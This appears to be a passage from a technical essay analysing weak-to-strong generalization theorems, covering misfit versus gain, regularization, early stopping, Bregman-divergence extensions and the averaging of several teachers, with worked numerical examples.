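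In the running example, the student's misfit and gain are both 0.09 if it can use only the signal coordinate, and both are zero if it can use all 1,001 coordinates.

A student trained to match its teacher can do worse than the teacher if the set of outputs available to the student isn't convex. Suppose the true answer is 0, the teacher predicts 1, and the student can output only 0 or 1.9. The student fits the teacher best by outputting 1.9, which gives it a squared error of 3.61, compared with the teacher's 1.

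In experiments on synthetic data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost equaled the misfit. The theorem fit less closely on real data, where they trained students on labels from eight small transformers that predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fats. Every student's error exceeded its teacher's error minus the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17. A second theorem allows for such discrepancies, with extra terms for finite samples and for targets that the student can only approximate. Still, the student with the smallest teacher error minus misfit had the lowest true error.

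Whether restricting the student's class counts as regularization depends on how the restriction arises. Charikar and colleagues point out that their objective has no regularization term, but forbidding the student to use the tail is mathematically the same as putting an infinite penalty on every tail weight. If an engineer freezes most of a network to keep the student from fitting the teacher's mistakes, it makes sense to call that explicit regularization. If the student's features could never represent those mistakes, nobody has constrained anything. Calling this regularization too would make the necessity claim true by definition, since the word would cover every student that cannot copy the teacher's mistakes.

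### Regularization can remove the signal instead

Preventing a student from copying its teacher does not ensure that it surpasses the teacher. Charikar and colleagues show this by making the model with better features the teacher. The student's misfit to the teacher's labels then corresponds to the accuracy it loses, because those labels are nearly correct and the student cannot represent them. The same thing happened without swapping the models when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one.

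Early stopping can fail in the same way even if the student can represent the target exactly. Keep the teacher's function from the running example, but suppose that the student's features give the signal a variance of 0.01 and each tail direction a variance of 1. The student now learns the teacher's mistakes first. Its error at time $t$ is

$$\big(0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-0.01t}\big)^2 + 0.09\,\big(1-e^{-t}\big)^2,$$

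which is 0.96 at $t = 7.5$ and 0.28 at $t = 100$. It never falls below the teacher's 0.10. No ridge penalty produces a gain here either, so the best this student can do is copy its teacher.

### Advice against overfitting under other losses

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, so it is worth asking how far these conclusions depend on squared error. A Bregman divergence generalizes squared distance. For a strictly convex function $\phi$, it is

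$$D_\phi(u,v) = \phi(u) - \phi(v) - \langle \nabla\phi(v),\, u - v\rangle.$$

Choosing $\phi(u) = \|u\|^2$ gives squared distance, and $\phi(u) = \sum_i u_i\log u_i$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions. Cross-entropy equals this divergence plus a term that does not depend on the prediction. Since a Bregman divergence is zero only when $u = v$, the argument that the student must copy the teacher also applies to all these losses.

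*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the misfit theorem to Bregman divergences for convex classes. For classification, it also covers weighted averages of $k$ strong models from a class that need not be convex, with an extra error term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, remove the convexity assumption by averaging over the randomness in training both models. Their main inequality is

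$$\mathbb{E}\,D_\phi(f^*, f_{\text{student}}) \le \mathbb{E}\,D_\phi(f^*, f_{\text{teacher}}) - \mathbb{E}\,D_\phi(f_{\text{student}}, f_{\text{teacher}}) + \epsilon.$$

The remainder $\epsilon$ is zero if the student equals its "posterior mean teacher", their term for a suitable average of all the teachers that could have led to this student. Because the misfit enters with a minus sign, they advise against fitting the teacher too closely and call regularization or early stopping to avoid this "theoretically justified".

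The inequality supports this advice less than it seems to, because $\epsilon$ can grow with the misfit. For squared error,

$$\epsilon = 2\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|f_{\text{student}} - \bar f_{\text{teacher}}\|^2}\;\sqrt{L_{\text{student}}},$$

where $\bar f_{\text{teacher}}$ is the posterior mean teacher. In the early-stopping model with unlimited labels, each of the student's coefficients is a known positive multiple of the teacher's. Only one teacher could have produced a given student, so $\bar f_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher itself. Writing $D$ for the misfit, the inequality then simplifies to

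$$\sqrt{L_{\text{student}}} \le \sqrt{L_{\text{teacher}}} + \sqrt{D}.$$

This bound is just the triangle inequality, and it weakens as the misfit grows. At $t = 7.5$ in the running example, it allows a student error of up to 0.35, but the actual error is 0.0106. The proof that early stopping works relies on the gap between signal and tail variances, which this inequality does not use.

The advice also concerns disagreement on the training set, whereas the inequality concerns disagreement on fresh inputs. An example in a revised version of the paper shows the difference. The teacher is linear in $d$ features of equal variance, with random weights that contribute energy $B$ to its output. The student has a ridge penalty and many more random features than $d$, and it is trained on $\gamma d$ weak labels, where $\gamma < 1$. Xu and colleagues prove that as the student grows, $\epsilon$ vanishes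 and the misfit approaches $B(1-\gamma)$, which guarantees a gain of that size. The penalty also becomes negligible in this limit, so the student achieves this gain while fitting every weak label, which is the overfitting the advice warns against.

The teacher in this example is also very poor. Under the theorem's assumptions, its output is uncorrelated with the target in the limit, so its error is $B$ higher than that of always predicting zero. The student reduces this excess to $B\gamma$ but still does worse than predicting zero.

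In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues vary the number of teachers, the model sizes and the loss function, but not the length of training. The reward models of Burns and colleagues provide better evidence for stopping early.

Their analysis gives stronger support for using several teachers. They trained teachers on separate subsets of the data and combined the teachers' predictions into one set of labels. On a dataset of product reviews, students trained on the combined labels had lower test loss than students of a single teacher. The running example shows why this can work without regularizing the student. If ten teachers each have a signal coefficient of 0.9 and independent tail errors of energy 0.09, averaging their labels cuts the tail energy to 0.009. A student that copies the average perfectly then has an error of 0.019, compared with 0.10 for each teacher.
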